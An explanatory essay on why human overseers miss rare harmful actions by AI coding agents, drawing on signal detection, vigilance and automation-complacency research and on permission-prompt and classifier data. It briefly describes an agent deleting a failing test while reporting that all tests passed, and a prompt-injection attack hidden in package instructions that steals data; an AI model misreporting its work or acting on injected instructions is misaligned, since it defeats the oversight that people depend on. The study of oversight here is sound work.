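The lenient criterion catches 3.4 more harmful actions on average but raises 1,358 more false alarms, or roughly 400 for each additional catch. It is the better choice only if missing a harmful action is worse than raising 400 false alarms. If each false alarm takes two minutes to clear up, 400 take about 13 hours. Few people would spend that long to prevent a badly named file, but it would be well worth the time to save a live database.

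The same reasoning gives the best criterion for any prevalence p, if correct decisions cost nothing:

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)]

If one action in 1,000 is harmful and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best criterion c is about 3.5. The reviewer would then catch less than 1% of the harmful actions, but this would be the right policy because a lower criterion would add more false alarms than catches. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, this roughly offsets the rarity of the harm, and the best c is about zero.

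The low-prevalence effect is therefore a problem when a reviewer's criterion reflects how rare faults are without giving enough weight to the harm they cause. Reviewers see every day that faults are rare, but they may never see the harm from a miss, which often falls on somebody else. False alarms, however, take up their own time and irritate their colleagues. Scurich (2022), who proposes using signal detection theory in aviation security, points out that the acceptable balance between the two errors is a value judgement. The theory can then combine that judgement with the prevalence of faults. An organisation that leaves the judgement to each reviewer will probably get a stricter criterion than it would have chosen, at least for irreversible actions.

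### After the first fault

Finding one fault can make a reviewer less likely to find another in the same material. Radiologists have studied this effect for more than 50 years as "satisfaction of search", a name that implies the reader is satisfied with the first find and stops looking. Psychologists now usually call it "subsequent search misses", because several mechanisms may be involved. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* explains that the effect also occurs in simple laboratory displays, where people who have found one letter T are more likely to miss a second.

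Someone who finds each of two targets 75% of the time, independently, will find both only 56% of the time, even if finding the first does not interfere with finding the second. Experimenters therefore measure the subsequent search miss effect by comparing how often people find a target after finding another with how often they find the same kind of target when it is alone. *Great expectations* (2021) describes two groups whose instructions led them to expect few or many targets. The groups found both targets on 56% and 53% of the trials that had two, which was not a significant difference, but they differed significantly in the size of the subsequent search miss effect, which takes the single-target results into account. The raw rate of about 55% is therefore a poor measure of how much the first find interfered, and a single percentage for the effect would be misleading.

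The original explanation is that people stop searching too soon after a first find, but experiments testing this have had mixed results. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) devised a new test called "Ghosts in the Forest", in which people looked for semi-transparent happy or angry faces in photographs of natural scenes. Each scene contained an easily visible face, a faint one, or one of each. The results supported the early-stopping explanation. The first find might also cause misses by taking up memory, or by preparing the person to notice more of the same kind.

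In the earlier example of a script that produces a sales report and secretly uploads the customer table, the reviewer might notice a wrong total. If code review works like these searches, noticing that error would make the reviewer more likely to miss the upload. The usual routine could make this worse, because the reviewer sends the script back, the agent corrects the total, and the reviewer checks only the correction. Rereading the whole script after a fix would give the reviewer another chance to find the upload, though this evidence doesn't show how many second faults reviewers would catch that way.

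These misses also make catch rates harder to use. A reviewer tested on files with one fault each may do worse on files with several, and an agent that has misunderstood its task could easily make several related errors.

### Changing how people search

The evidence is mixed on whether slowing people down helps when they stop searching too soon. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 by giving "speeding tickets" to people who answered too quickly. Peltier and Becker report that people took longer to answer "absent" but were no more accurate, and that neither their criterion nor their d′ changed. They may have decided as quickly as before and then waited. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may instead have delayed the start of the search, or that the delay was too short to overcome the habit of answering "absent". Caruso and colleagues cite another study in which forced delays did reduce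 the criterion shift. A countdown before an "approve" button becomes active would still be a weak safeguard, because a reviewer can spend the wait looking elsewhere.

Dividing the material into smaller portions did not help either. In *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence*, Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) split the items in each search into two sets and presented them in separate places, at separate times, or both, but the low-prevalence effect remained. On this evidence, breaking a long log into short pages would not make up for the rarity of faults, though it may make the log more comfortable to read.

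Another idea is to show people where they have already looked. Peltier and Becker tested it in four experiments with the Waldo cartoons and letter displays described earlier:

| What people saw | Catch rate without and with feedback | False alarm rate without and with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Waldo cartoon under a grey layer that cleared where they looked | 65% → 76% | 15% → 12% |
| Waldo cartoon that turned grey where they had looked | 66% → 53% | 9% → 10% |
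| Waldo cartoon that cleared section by section, at a fixed pace | 71% → 59% | 22% → 27% |
| Letters that turned grey after a look | 35% → 32% | 2% → 3% |
| Letters under a grey layer that cleared where they looked | 35% → 37% | 2% → 6% |

The last two rows come from the same experiment and share a comparison group. Only the first version helped, and the statistical evidence for it was weak. The second version did harm. Eye tracking suggests that the grey covering made a section of the Waldo cartoon seem finished after one look, which is not enough because each section contains many figures. People returned to a section they had already visited 13% of the time, compared with 30% without feedback, and they gave up after 19 seconds instead of 30.

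A log viewer that greys out the lines a reviewer has already read could have the same drawback, because it would discourage the reviewer from going back to an early line after a later one reveals its purpose.

Rewards have had more success. Hadjipanayi and colleagues had people search for any of three targets under a time limit, earning points toward a £25 lottery. When the rarer targets earned more points, people found them faster and missed fewer of them than when all targets earned the same. Prevalence still had more influence than reward. One earlier study restored the detection of rare targets by paying more for them, but two others had contradictory results. Such a scheme would also be hard to run in real work, since an employer can reward only the catches it can confirm, and paying for every report, right or wrong, would mostly produce false alarms.

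Experimenters have also changed what people believe about their own errors. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) includes a mammogram test in which participants received exaggerated reports of how many cancers they were missing. According to Caruso and colleagues, participants became so ready to report a cancer that the usual bias reversed. This shows that people's criterion for reporting a cancer can change, but the method requires deceiving reviewers, who might stop trusting accurate reports too if they found out.

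A more promising approach is to change the question people answer. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* describes three experiments, with about 40 adults in each. On every trial, people picked the item that most resembled the target, whether or not a target was present, instead of saying whether there was one. This needed no training and greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect. It probably helps that people can no longer answer "nothing here", so they have to keep comparing items until they have a candidate.

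A reviewer could do something similar by naming the most dangerous action in each log before deciding whether to approve the work. Someone would still have to judge whether that action was harmful, and a strict criterion for harm could lead them to let it through. The reviewer would also need a good idea of what a dangerous action looks like, and danger is easier to recognize in a picture of a tool than in a line of code whose effect depends on another file.

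## Watching a system that seldom fails

In the searches described so far, people looked at one picture, gave an answer and went on to the next. An overseer may watch an agent run for hours and seldom need to respond. Psychologists have found two more reasons why such a person misses faults. Detection tends to decline during a long spell of monitoring (the vigilance decrement), and people check an automated system less when it has usually been right (automation complacency).

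### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and highly motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the attention of tank crews, recounts that the Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth undertook it.

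Mackworth's "clock test" had a six-inch pointer that moved round a plain white face, one step every second. The pointer skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, about once in a hundred steps, and participants had to report each skip. Shalev (2022), in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, describes how Mackworth varied the session length and what else people had to do. Participants missed many more skips after the first half hour and did not improve as the session went on. Those who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely.

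In one version of Mackworth's experiment, participants also had to wait for a telephone call, which came after an hour with a message urging them to try harder. Waiting made them worse overall, but their detection improved sharply when the call came. The call both interrupted and encouraged them, so we can't tell from this version which helped. The interruption seems more likely, because in another version, warning people to be on high alert and to expect more skips at certain moments made no difference.

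The decline in detection is usually moderate. In Mackworth's test, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reproduces results from three laboratories that presented about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%, and in the other two from around 70% to just over 50%. Across many tasks, the decline is complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

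A signal's visibility may matter more than how long people have been watching. Teichner (1972) pooled 37 studies using simple signals and found that the detection rate depended mainly on how well people could detect the signal at the start.

### Which tasks show the decline

Mackworth's skip lasted only a moment, and anyone who missed it could not look again. Donald Broadbent, who reviewed the research in 1971, concluded that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. A log stays on the screen, so the vigilance decrement is a greater worry for someone who must stop a command before it finishes than for someone who audits the record the next morning.

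When detection does decline, the cause may be a lower d′, a stricter criterion or both. Researchers have argued about this since 1963. By 1977 John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, could cite about 30 new applications of it to monitoring. In these, the criterion consistently became stricter. d′ fell much less often, and when it did, it fell by about 20%.

Raja Parasuraman then found that, in the studies he reviewed, d′ fell only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. He confirmed this in an experiment. People who listened for a tone hidden in bursts of noise kept the same d′ for 45 minutes, and so did people who listened for a slightly louder tone in a slow series. Only those who listened for the louder tone in a fast series, with 30 sounds a minute, became worse at telling the sounds apart.

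A meta-analysis by Judi See and colleagues in 1995 found losses in a much wider range of tasks. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and d′ or a similar measure fell in the great majority of them. The average effect size was 0.73, measured against the random variation within each study, so this is not a change in d′ itself. Klein and Feltmate report how the predicted loss depended on the kind of task as events came faster, over a range of 5 to 60 a minute:

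| | Physical differences, such as brightness or loudness | Letters, digits or other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Everything needed is in view | Loss shrinks slightly | Loss grows from near 0 to 0.5 |
| Comparison with something remembered | Loss grows from near 0 to 1.0 | Loss shrinks slightly |

Reading an agent's log probably belongs in the bottom right cell, since the reader works with symbols and has to remember earlier lines. Going by these figures, a log that scrolled faster would not make the decline steeper. But such experiments used symbols like a blurry zero among other blurry digits, and a line of code is much harder to interpret.

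Some of these losses may also be artefacts. If people make almost no false alarms to begin with, a stricter criterion can lower only the catch rate, which looks like a loss of discriminability. In 2016 David Thomson and colleagues tested this by having people pick out words for four-legged creatures. For one group, the other words included a few lures, which named creatures without four legs and were as common as the targets. People made enough false alarms on the lures to measure. When the researchers compared responses to targets and lures, they found that the criterion had become stricter over time but discriminability had not changed.

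Nicholas Fraulini and colleagues objected that Thomson's group had ignored large parts of the literature. Klein and Feltmate agree with Fraulini's group, and think somebody should repeat the work of See and colleagues with methods that avoid the artefact.

### Why detection declines

According to resource theory, continuous use depletes a limited supply of attention. Mindlessness theory holds that a monotonous task becomes automatic and the mind wanders. A third account is that people gradually learn how rare the signals are and adjust their threshold for reporting one accordingly.

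The formulas for catch rates and false alarms make the differences clearer. They need one addition, L, for the share of the time when the person isn't attending at all:

catch rate = (1 − L) × Φ(d′/2 − c)

false alarm rate = (1 − L) × Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Depleting a resource would lower d′, learning that signals are rare would raise c, and mind wandering would raise L. For a reviewer who starts with a d′ of 2, a criterion of zero and full attention, each change below lowers the catch rate for an ordinary fault from 84% to 77%. The last column shows the catch rate for a glaring fault, which stands out from harmless items twice as far as an ordinary one.

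| What has changed | Catch rate, ordinary fault | False alarm rate | Catch rate, glaring fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 84% | 16% | 99.9% |
| d′ has fallen to 1.5 | 77% | 23% | 99% |
| c has risen to 0.25 | 77% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Attention is elsewhere 8% of the time | 77% | 15% | 92% |

Overseers miss many glaring faults only when their minds wander. An organisation that worries mainly about blatant and catastrophic actions should therefore care most about these lapses (L), even if they explain little of the overall decline.

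False alarms usually become less frequent during a session, so a loss of discriminability can't fully explain why observers miss more signals over time. In 2021 Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani varied the strength of the signal and compared early with late performance to separate three possible changes: lower discriminability, greater reluctance to report a signal, and more lapses of attention. They found evidence of all three. When another group applied the method to a large set of online and laboratory data, lapses accounted for what had looked like a loss of discriminability.

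Resource theory fits the finding that performance tends to decline more steeply on harder tasks. It fits less well with how quickly people recover, as Mackworth's participants did when the telephone rang. It also fits poorly with experiments by Jack Adams and colleagues, in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and showed little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Mindlessness theory could explain that result, since a complicated display gives the mind less opportunity to wander, but it doesn't easily explain the declines that occur in complex and engaging work.

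Angus Craig's 1978 reanalysis of 30 published studies gives the third account good support. He found that people begin by reporting more signals than there are, then report fewer until the number of reports roughly matches the number of signals. On this view, the vigilance decrement is partly the low-prevalence effect developing as people learn how rare signals are. But people who have learned that skips are rare still know it after a rest, so learning alone can't explain why a half-hour break restored performance in Mackworth's test. Klein and Feltmate conclude that each explanation is partly true and that several usually operate at once, which seems right.

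### Is the limit biological?

Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is impossible for people, however skilled or motivated. They point out that attention rises and falls several times a second, and that the brain networks and chemical systems behind it fluctuate too. They note that elite soldiers and Buddhist monks can concentrate for unusually long periods, but close examination still reveals lapses. Within ten minutes, they add, experienced lifeguards become worse at spotting a drowning swimmer.

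Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which jumping spiders, like people, detected fewer and fewer targets over about 12 minutes, and caffeine reduced the decline. Dolphins, however, kept detecting tones for 120 hours, probably because they can sleep with one half of the brain at a time. If that explanation is correct, the limit on sustained attention depends on how a species' brain works, much as Sharpe and Tyndall propose.

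Little follows from the argument. Designers of oversight systems can work with imperfect vigilance, but they need to know whether the catch rate after two hours will be 80% or 30%. A fluctuation that repeats several times a second can't explain a decline over half an hour. In a later paper, *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) take a milder position. They say it is an open question whether a hard limit exists, and they accept that laboratory findings don't always carry over to real workplaces. They still regard watching an automated system for rare failures as perhaps the worst possible job for human attention, and they expect AI to create more such jobs.

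Peter Hancock argues that the conditions researchers use to measure the vigilance decrement create it. Most of the experiments do give people a dull, meaningless task that they have no control over. Testing his claim requires studying professionals doing their normal work.

### A million mammograms

The largest such test is a randomised trial in the English breast screening service. Two readers examine each woman's mammograms, in batches that take about half an hour. If both readers go through a batch in the same order, any decline in attention affects the same women twice. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether it would help if one reader read the batch in reverse order, so that a fresh reader saw the images a tired one had seen. Earlier records from eight centres suggested that this might find one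 extra cancer for every 2,000 women.

The trial included 1,194,147 women, 360 readers and 46 screening centres. For each batch, a computer chose at random whether the readers went through it in the same order or in opposite orders.

| | Opposite orders | Same order |
|---|---|---|
| Women with a cancer detected | 0.88% | 0.87% |
| Women recalled for further tests | 4.14% | 4.17% |
| Cases on which the two readers disagreed | 3.43% | 3.48% |

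None of the differences was statistically significant. Reversing the order would have no effect if readers did not get worse during a batch, so the researchers also tracked how individual first readers performed from start to finish. Their measured cancer detection rate was practically the same for the fortieth woman as for the first. But the share of women they wanted to recall fell from 6.4% to 4.6%, which means they raised fewer false alarms as they went on.

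This is strong evidence against a steep decline, though a small one remains possible. If the readers only became stricter about whom to recall, they should also have missed a few more cancers. For readers who initially catch 85% of cancers, the signal detection formulas put that loss at 2% to 6% of the cancers they would have found, depending on which of the trial's estimates of the fall in recalls one uses. The confidence interval for the change in detection runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 5%, so the trial can't exclude a loss of that size. The trial also couldn't count cancers that both readers missed.

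Other weaknesses matter less. The second reader could look up the first reader's decision in 30 of the 46 centres, but the result was the same in the 16 centres where the system hid it. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their images read as planned. The batches lasted 20 to 30 minutes, which is long enough for most of the usual decline to appear.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues did not record how many breaks the readers took, and readers who can rest when they like may never reach the state that Mackworth measured. A mammogram also stays on the screen until the reader is done with it. A reviewer working through a queue of an agent's finished work can also rest at will and spend as long as they need on each item. They may flag fewer items toward the end of the queue, but the trial gives little reason to expect the catch rate to collapse after half an hour. An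 overseer who has to catch a dangerous command as it scrolls past is closer to the airmen over the Bay of Biscay.

### The ironies of automation

The other danger comes from the system's good record. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about chemical plants and aircraft, but much of her argument applies to AI agents. She argued that designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate, including watching the automation.

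Bainbridge thought that monitoring a system that seldom fails was close to impossible. Citing Mackworth, she argued that even a highly motivated person can't watch a source on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can help, but somebody still has to notice when it stops working. Keeping a written log doesn't guarantee attention, since operators can write down numbers without taking them in. The mammogram trial suggests that her half-hour limit is too strict for some kinds of work, but the rest of her argument doesn't depend on that limit.

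A plant installs a computer because the computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The person therefore can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge asked on what grounds a human should overrule a computer that was installed because human judgement wasn't good enough. A good automatic controller can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the situation is beyond control, so she recommended that automatic systems fail obviously.

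Operators who only watch also lose the skills and knowledge they would need in an emergency. In manually controlled plants, operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator suddenly called in by an alarm has had no such preparation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

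A developer overseeing a coding agent has one advantage over Bainbridge's plant operator. The agent may write code faster than the developer, and sometimes better, but the developer knows things about the purpose of the work that the agent may not. Alexey Grigorev knew that the live website had to survive, but when he approved the command that deleted it, he lacked a current picture of the files the agent was using. Bainbridge said that a passive monitor loses this kind of knowledge.

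### Constant and changing reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, measured how consistent automation reliability affects the people monitoring it. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The share of malfunctions the routine detected stayed either low or high throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

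After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using automation whose reliability varied. When people had only the monitoring task to do, they did it very well, and the automation's reliability made no difference.

People did badly only when they had something else to do, which distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement. If time alone had worn them down, they should also have done badly when monitoring was their only task, and probably worse, since it was duller. The comparison also suggests that people can become complacent even when the automation's record isn't very good, because the constant group included people with low-reliability automation. An unchanging record may be enough for people to get into the habit of looking elsewhere.

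Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research and concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. On this account, complacency is mainly a shift of attention rather than a smug attitude. People with too much to do attend less to the task that seems able to run without them.

Parasuraman and Manzey combined complacency and automation bias, which researchers had mostly studied separately, in one model centred on attention. Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own search for information. It can lead people to miss a problem because the system did not point it out, or to follow bad advice despite evidence against it. When an agent ends its work with a summary, a reviewer can make either mistake. For example, a reviewer who reads that all tests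 passed may not open the test file, where the agent has deleted the test that failed.

This account describes how developers work with agents better than the picture of a guard staring at a screen. Developers usually give an agent a long task so they can do something else in the meantime. The 1993 experiment therefore gives more cause for concern about a developer who glances at an agent between other jobs than about one who has nothing else to do.

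### How often should an overseer check?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that looking less often at a reliable system may be right, because every look takes attention from something else. Even an operator who divides attention as well as possible will miss some failures while looking elsewhere, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers must work out how often the operator should have looked and show that he or she looked less often.

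The best rate depends on how often the system fails, what a check costs and what a missed failure costs. Suppose an agent runs continuously and its faults do damage until somebody notices them. Let f be the number of faults per hour, k the time a check takes, and h the repair time that each hour of unnoticed damage adds. If the overseer checks every T hours and each check finds any fault that is there, a fault lasts T/2 hours on average. The total cost per hour is then

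k/T + f × h × T/2

and it is lowest when

T = √(2k / (f × h)).

With one fault in 100 hours, a three-minute check and 150 minutes of repairs for each hour of damage, the best interval is two hours. Greater reliability lengthens it:

| Average time between faults | Best interval between checks | Average time a fault goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| 400 hours | 4 hours | 2 hours |
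| 10,000 hours | 20 hours | 10 hours |

An overseer who halves the number of checks when the agent becomes four times as reliable is therefore acting sensibly, even though each fault now lasts twice as long. With a fault every 100 hours, someone who checks only every eight hours loses a total of 6.4 minutes per hour instead of 3, and is complacent by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

If each check has only a 50% chance of finding the fault, independent of the other checks, the best interval in the first row falls from two hours to about 70 minutes. Extra checks don't help if the overseer overlooks the fault for the same reason every time.

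Periodic checks are also no use against an action that does all its damage at once, such as deleting a database. A reviewer has to examine that kind of action before it runs, which is worthwhile if

chance that the action is harmful × chance that the reviewer catches it × cost of the harm > cost of the check.

If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer catches half of the harmful actions, and each check takes a minute, the reviewer spends an average of 2,000 minutes, or about 33 hours, for each one caught. Checking is therefore worthwhile only when the average harmful action would do more harm than losing that much work time. Few routine edits would do that much harm, but many deletions would.

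*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied this approach to a flight simulation with one automated task. In its model, unlike in the simple formula above, the best way to divide attention was the same however reliable the automation was, so the right standard depends on the details of the task. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they improved over time. Growing complacency should have made them worse, so it may be the wrong explanation for their poor detection.

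The objection is logically sound and changes how the 1993 results should be read. It is less reassuring about AI agents, because overseers rarely know the numbers the formula requires. They estimate the failure rate from their own experience, which leaves out the faults they missed. If an agent gets one action in 100 wrong, even a reviewer who catches every fault will see none in a run of 300 actions about one time in 20. If the reviewer catches only half the faults, a clean run is just as likely from an agent that gets one action in 50 wrong. An agent's record on small tasks may also be a poor guide to how it will do on a large one, or after its developer has replaced the underlying model. An overseer can therefore check as often as their estimate warrants and still check far too seldom for the agent's actual failure rate.

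### Separating time, trust and rarity

The vigilance decrement depends on how long a person has been watching, and automation complacency depends on the person's other tasks and on how the system has behaved so far. The low-prevalence effect can occur even in a short session with no competing task.

In a 1969 experiment, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun found that the rarity of targets affected people's responses and also increased the effect of time. A row of six discs appeared every two seconds, and people had to say when one was slightly larger than the rest, which happened on between 2% and 36% of trials. When the larger disc was rarer, people made fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms. Their criterion also became stricter over the session, especially when targets were rarer, but their d′ did not change.

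Studies of breast screening show a similar pattern. Radiologists tested by Evans and colleagues missed more cancers in the clinic, where cancer was rare, than in the laboratory, where it was common. The laboratory session lasted about three hours, so a shorter spell of reading can't explain its better results. In the English trial, readers detected cancers at a steady rate throughout a batch. Rarity seems to make these professionals miss more cancers than half an hour of reading does, although the studies took place in different countries and measured different things.

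With an AI agent, all three tend to change together. By late afternoon, a developer may have supervised the agent for hours, seen it succeed hundreds of times, and started on other work. If the developer catches fewer faults than in the morning, any of these changes could be the cause. An experiment could separate them by keeping the fault rate constant through the session and giving only some developers a second task. It would also need to record which actions the developers opened, to distinguish faults they never looked at from faults they judged too leniently.

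The best way to catch more faults depends on where they are being missed. Suppose a developer opens 40% of the faulty actions, pays attention to 92% of those, and reports half the faults attended to. The developer then catches 0.40 × 0.92 × 0.50, or about 18%, of all faults. Eliminating every lapse of attention would raise this only to 20%. A more lenient criterion for reporting, which caught 84% of the faults attended to, would raise it to 31% but produce more false alarms. Opening every action would raise it to 46%, if the extra reading didn't make the developer less careful with each one.

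## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

A permission prompt holds an action until somebody answers, so a developer can't let the action through by ignoring the prompt. When the model in Claude Code proposes an action, such as a shell command (a line of text that makes the computer run a program), the software first checks it against the user's rules. A deny rule blocks the action and an allow rule lets it through. If no rule settles it, the software displays the action and waits for the user to approve or reject it. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the "Manual" setting produces prompts for most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, but not for reading files in the working folder. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, prompts less often by default. It runs commands freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off area of the computer, and prompts the user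 only when an action would reach outside it.

An approval prompt doesn't always contain what the user needs to know. The command `npm run analyze` runs whatever script the project's settings file lists under the name "analyze", and the agent may have edited that file earlier. An action that is acceptable on its own can also complete something the user has forbidden, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes. Suppose a user tells an agent never to publish customers' names. The agent adds some names to an internal report, and twenty approval prompts later, at the user's request, it posts the report on the company's website. A user who has forgotten that the report contains names has no reason to refuse the posting.

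### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts, and in August Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The company attributes the high rate largely to approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The approval rate alone doesn't prove that. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI, 720 of which would have led to a prompt. An automated reviewer allowed 713 of those. A person who agreed with it every time would have approved 99%, which is more than Claude Code's users do. The automated reviewer makes mistakes, so the 1% it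 refused isn't the true share of dangerous actions. But a similar check at Anthropic blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 actions that agents took for the company's own staff. Users may also refuse an action because the agent is taking the wrong approach, so they probably refused some of the 3% for reasons other than danger.

Anthropic contrasts the prompts with plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before it starts. Users reject 39% of plans, so they clearly don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan contains much more to disagree with than a command that runs some tests, so we would expect users to reject plans more often even if they read both. The difference therefore doesn't show whether they ignore the prompts.

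The approval rate also leaves out every action that never produced a prompt. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without one. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command that starts a language interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or of those with rules. The second kind of rule allows nearly as much as the first, since a Python script can do almost anything. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or told the software to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed.

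These choices are better evidence that people find the prompts a burden. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who said that answering them defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". In August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, judges actions in place of the user.

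### One dangerous command per session

To measure what people catch, an experimenter has to know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier.

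The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 that the tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

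If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

A second check is most useful when it catches what the first one misses, and the testers did especially poorly at this. They refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% (6 of 116) of those it allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The difference is unlikely to be chance, and the obvious explanation is that some commands were harder than others for both people and software to recognize as harmful. But Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, so a few deceptive ones could account for the overlap.

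Adding a person to the classifier would also block many harmless actions. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are dangerous, and the person refuses 3% of the harmless ones, about the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse prompts in general. The person would stop 0.6 more dangerous actions on average and about 3,000 harmless ones, although some of those refusals might be worthwhile for other reasons.

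A human reviewer could still catch some of what a classifier misses. The testers answered every prompt themselves, without a classifier to remove the routine ones. Someone who saw only a few doubtful actions a day might examine them much more closely. If that person caught half of what the classifier missed, the combined catch rate would rise to 94.5%.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. If they judged the prompts they read as well as before, the share they read must have fallen by more than two-thirds. This could be a vigilance decrement, but by then they had also seen 50 harmless prompts in a row and had good reason to expect another. The drop could also reflect which testers reached the late prompts. People who click quickly get through more prompts, so they would be over-represented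 among the late cases unless the experimenters chose the position of the dangerous command at random. Anthropic doesn't say how it chose the position.

It is uncertain how far the 13.6% applies to developers at work. The testers had no stake in the code, which probably made them less careful than developers whose own databases are at risk. Knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, but they may have concentrated on the coding and treated the prompts as a nuisance. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the experiment while announcing auto mode as the default and promoting the mode as a way to get more work done. Readers can calculate the overlap between testers and classifier from the published counts, but Anthropic gave no counts for the early and late rates.

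Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He was more worried about attacks hidden in material the agent reads, and wanted independent confirmation that auto mode stops them. In his example, the instructions for a software package tell the agent to fetch some files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper program steals data. The command that starts the program looks ordinary, so a careful person reading the approval prompt would have little reason to suspect it too.

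Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This makes sense only if people review those changes far better than the testers reviewed theirs. They may well, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts whose owners had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manual approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

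These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often serious harm occurs in either mode. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions in each mode, 6 of them contain serious harm, and the safety systems flag all 6. If the systems flag 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though auto mode prevented no serious harm. Anthropic doesn't report the flagging rates, so we can't tell whether this happened.

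Users also choose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends Manual for sensitive work and unfamiliar code, where an agent can do more damage. Even in a manual session, the user's allow rules approve some actions automatically, so some of the harmful actions may never have appeared in a prompt. The comparison is useful because the harm was real, unlike in the experiment, but it is weak evidence about how well people read prompts.

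### When a third of the commands are threats

People catch far more threats when they know threats are common. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed about 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them, compared with the 86% that Anthropic's testers missed.

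| Type of threat | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Obviously destructive, such as deleting everything on the disk | 11.7% |
| Lasting changes to the system, such as a hidden scheduled task | 23.8% |
| Sending data out or running unknown code | 33.4% |
| Reading files the task doesn't need, such as stored passwords | 35.0% |

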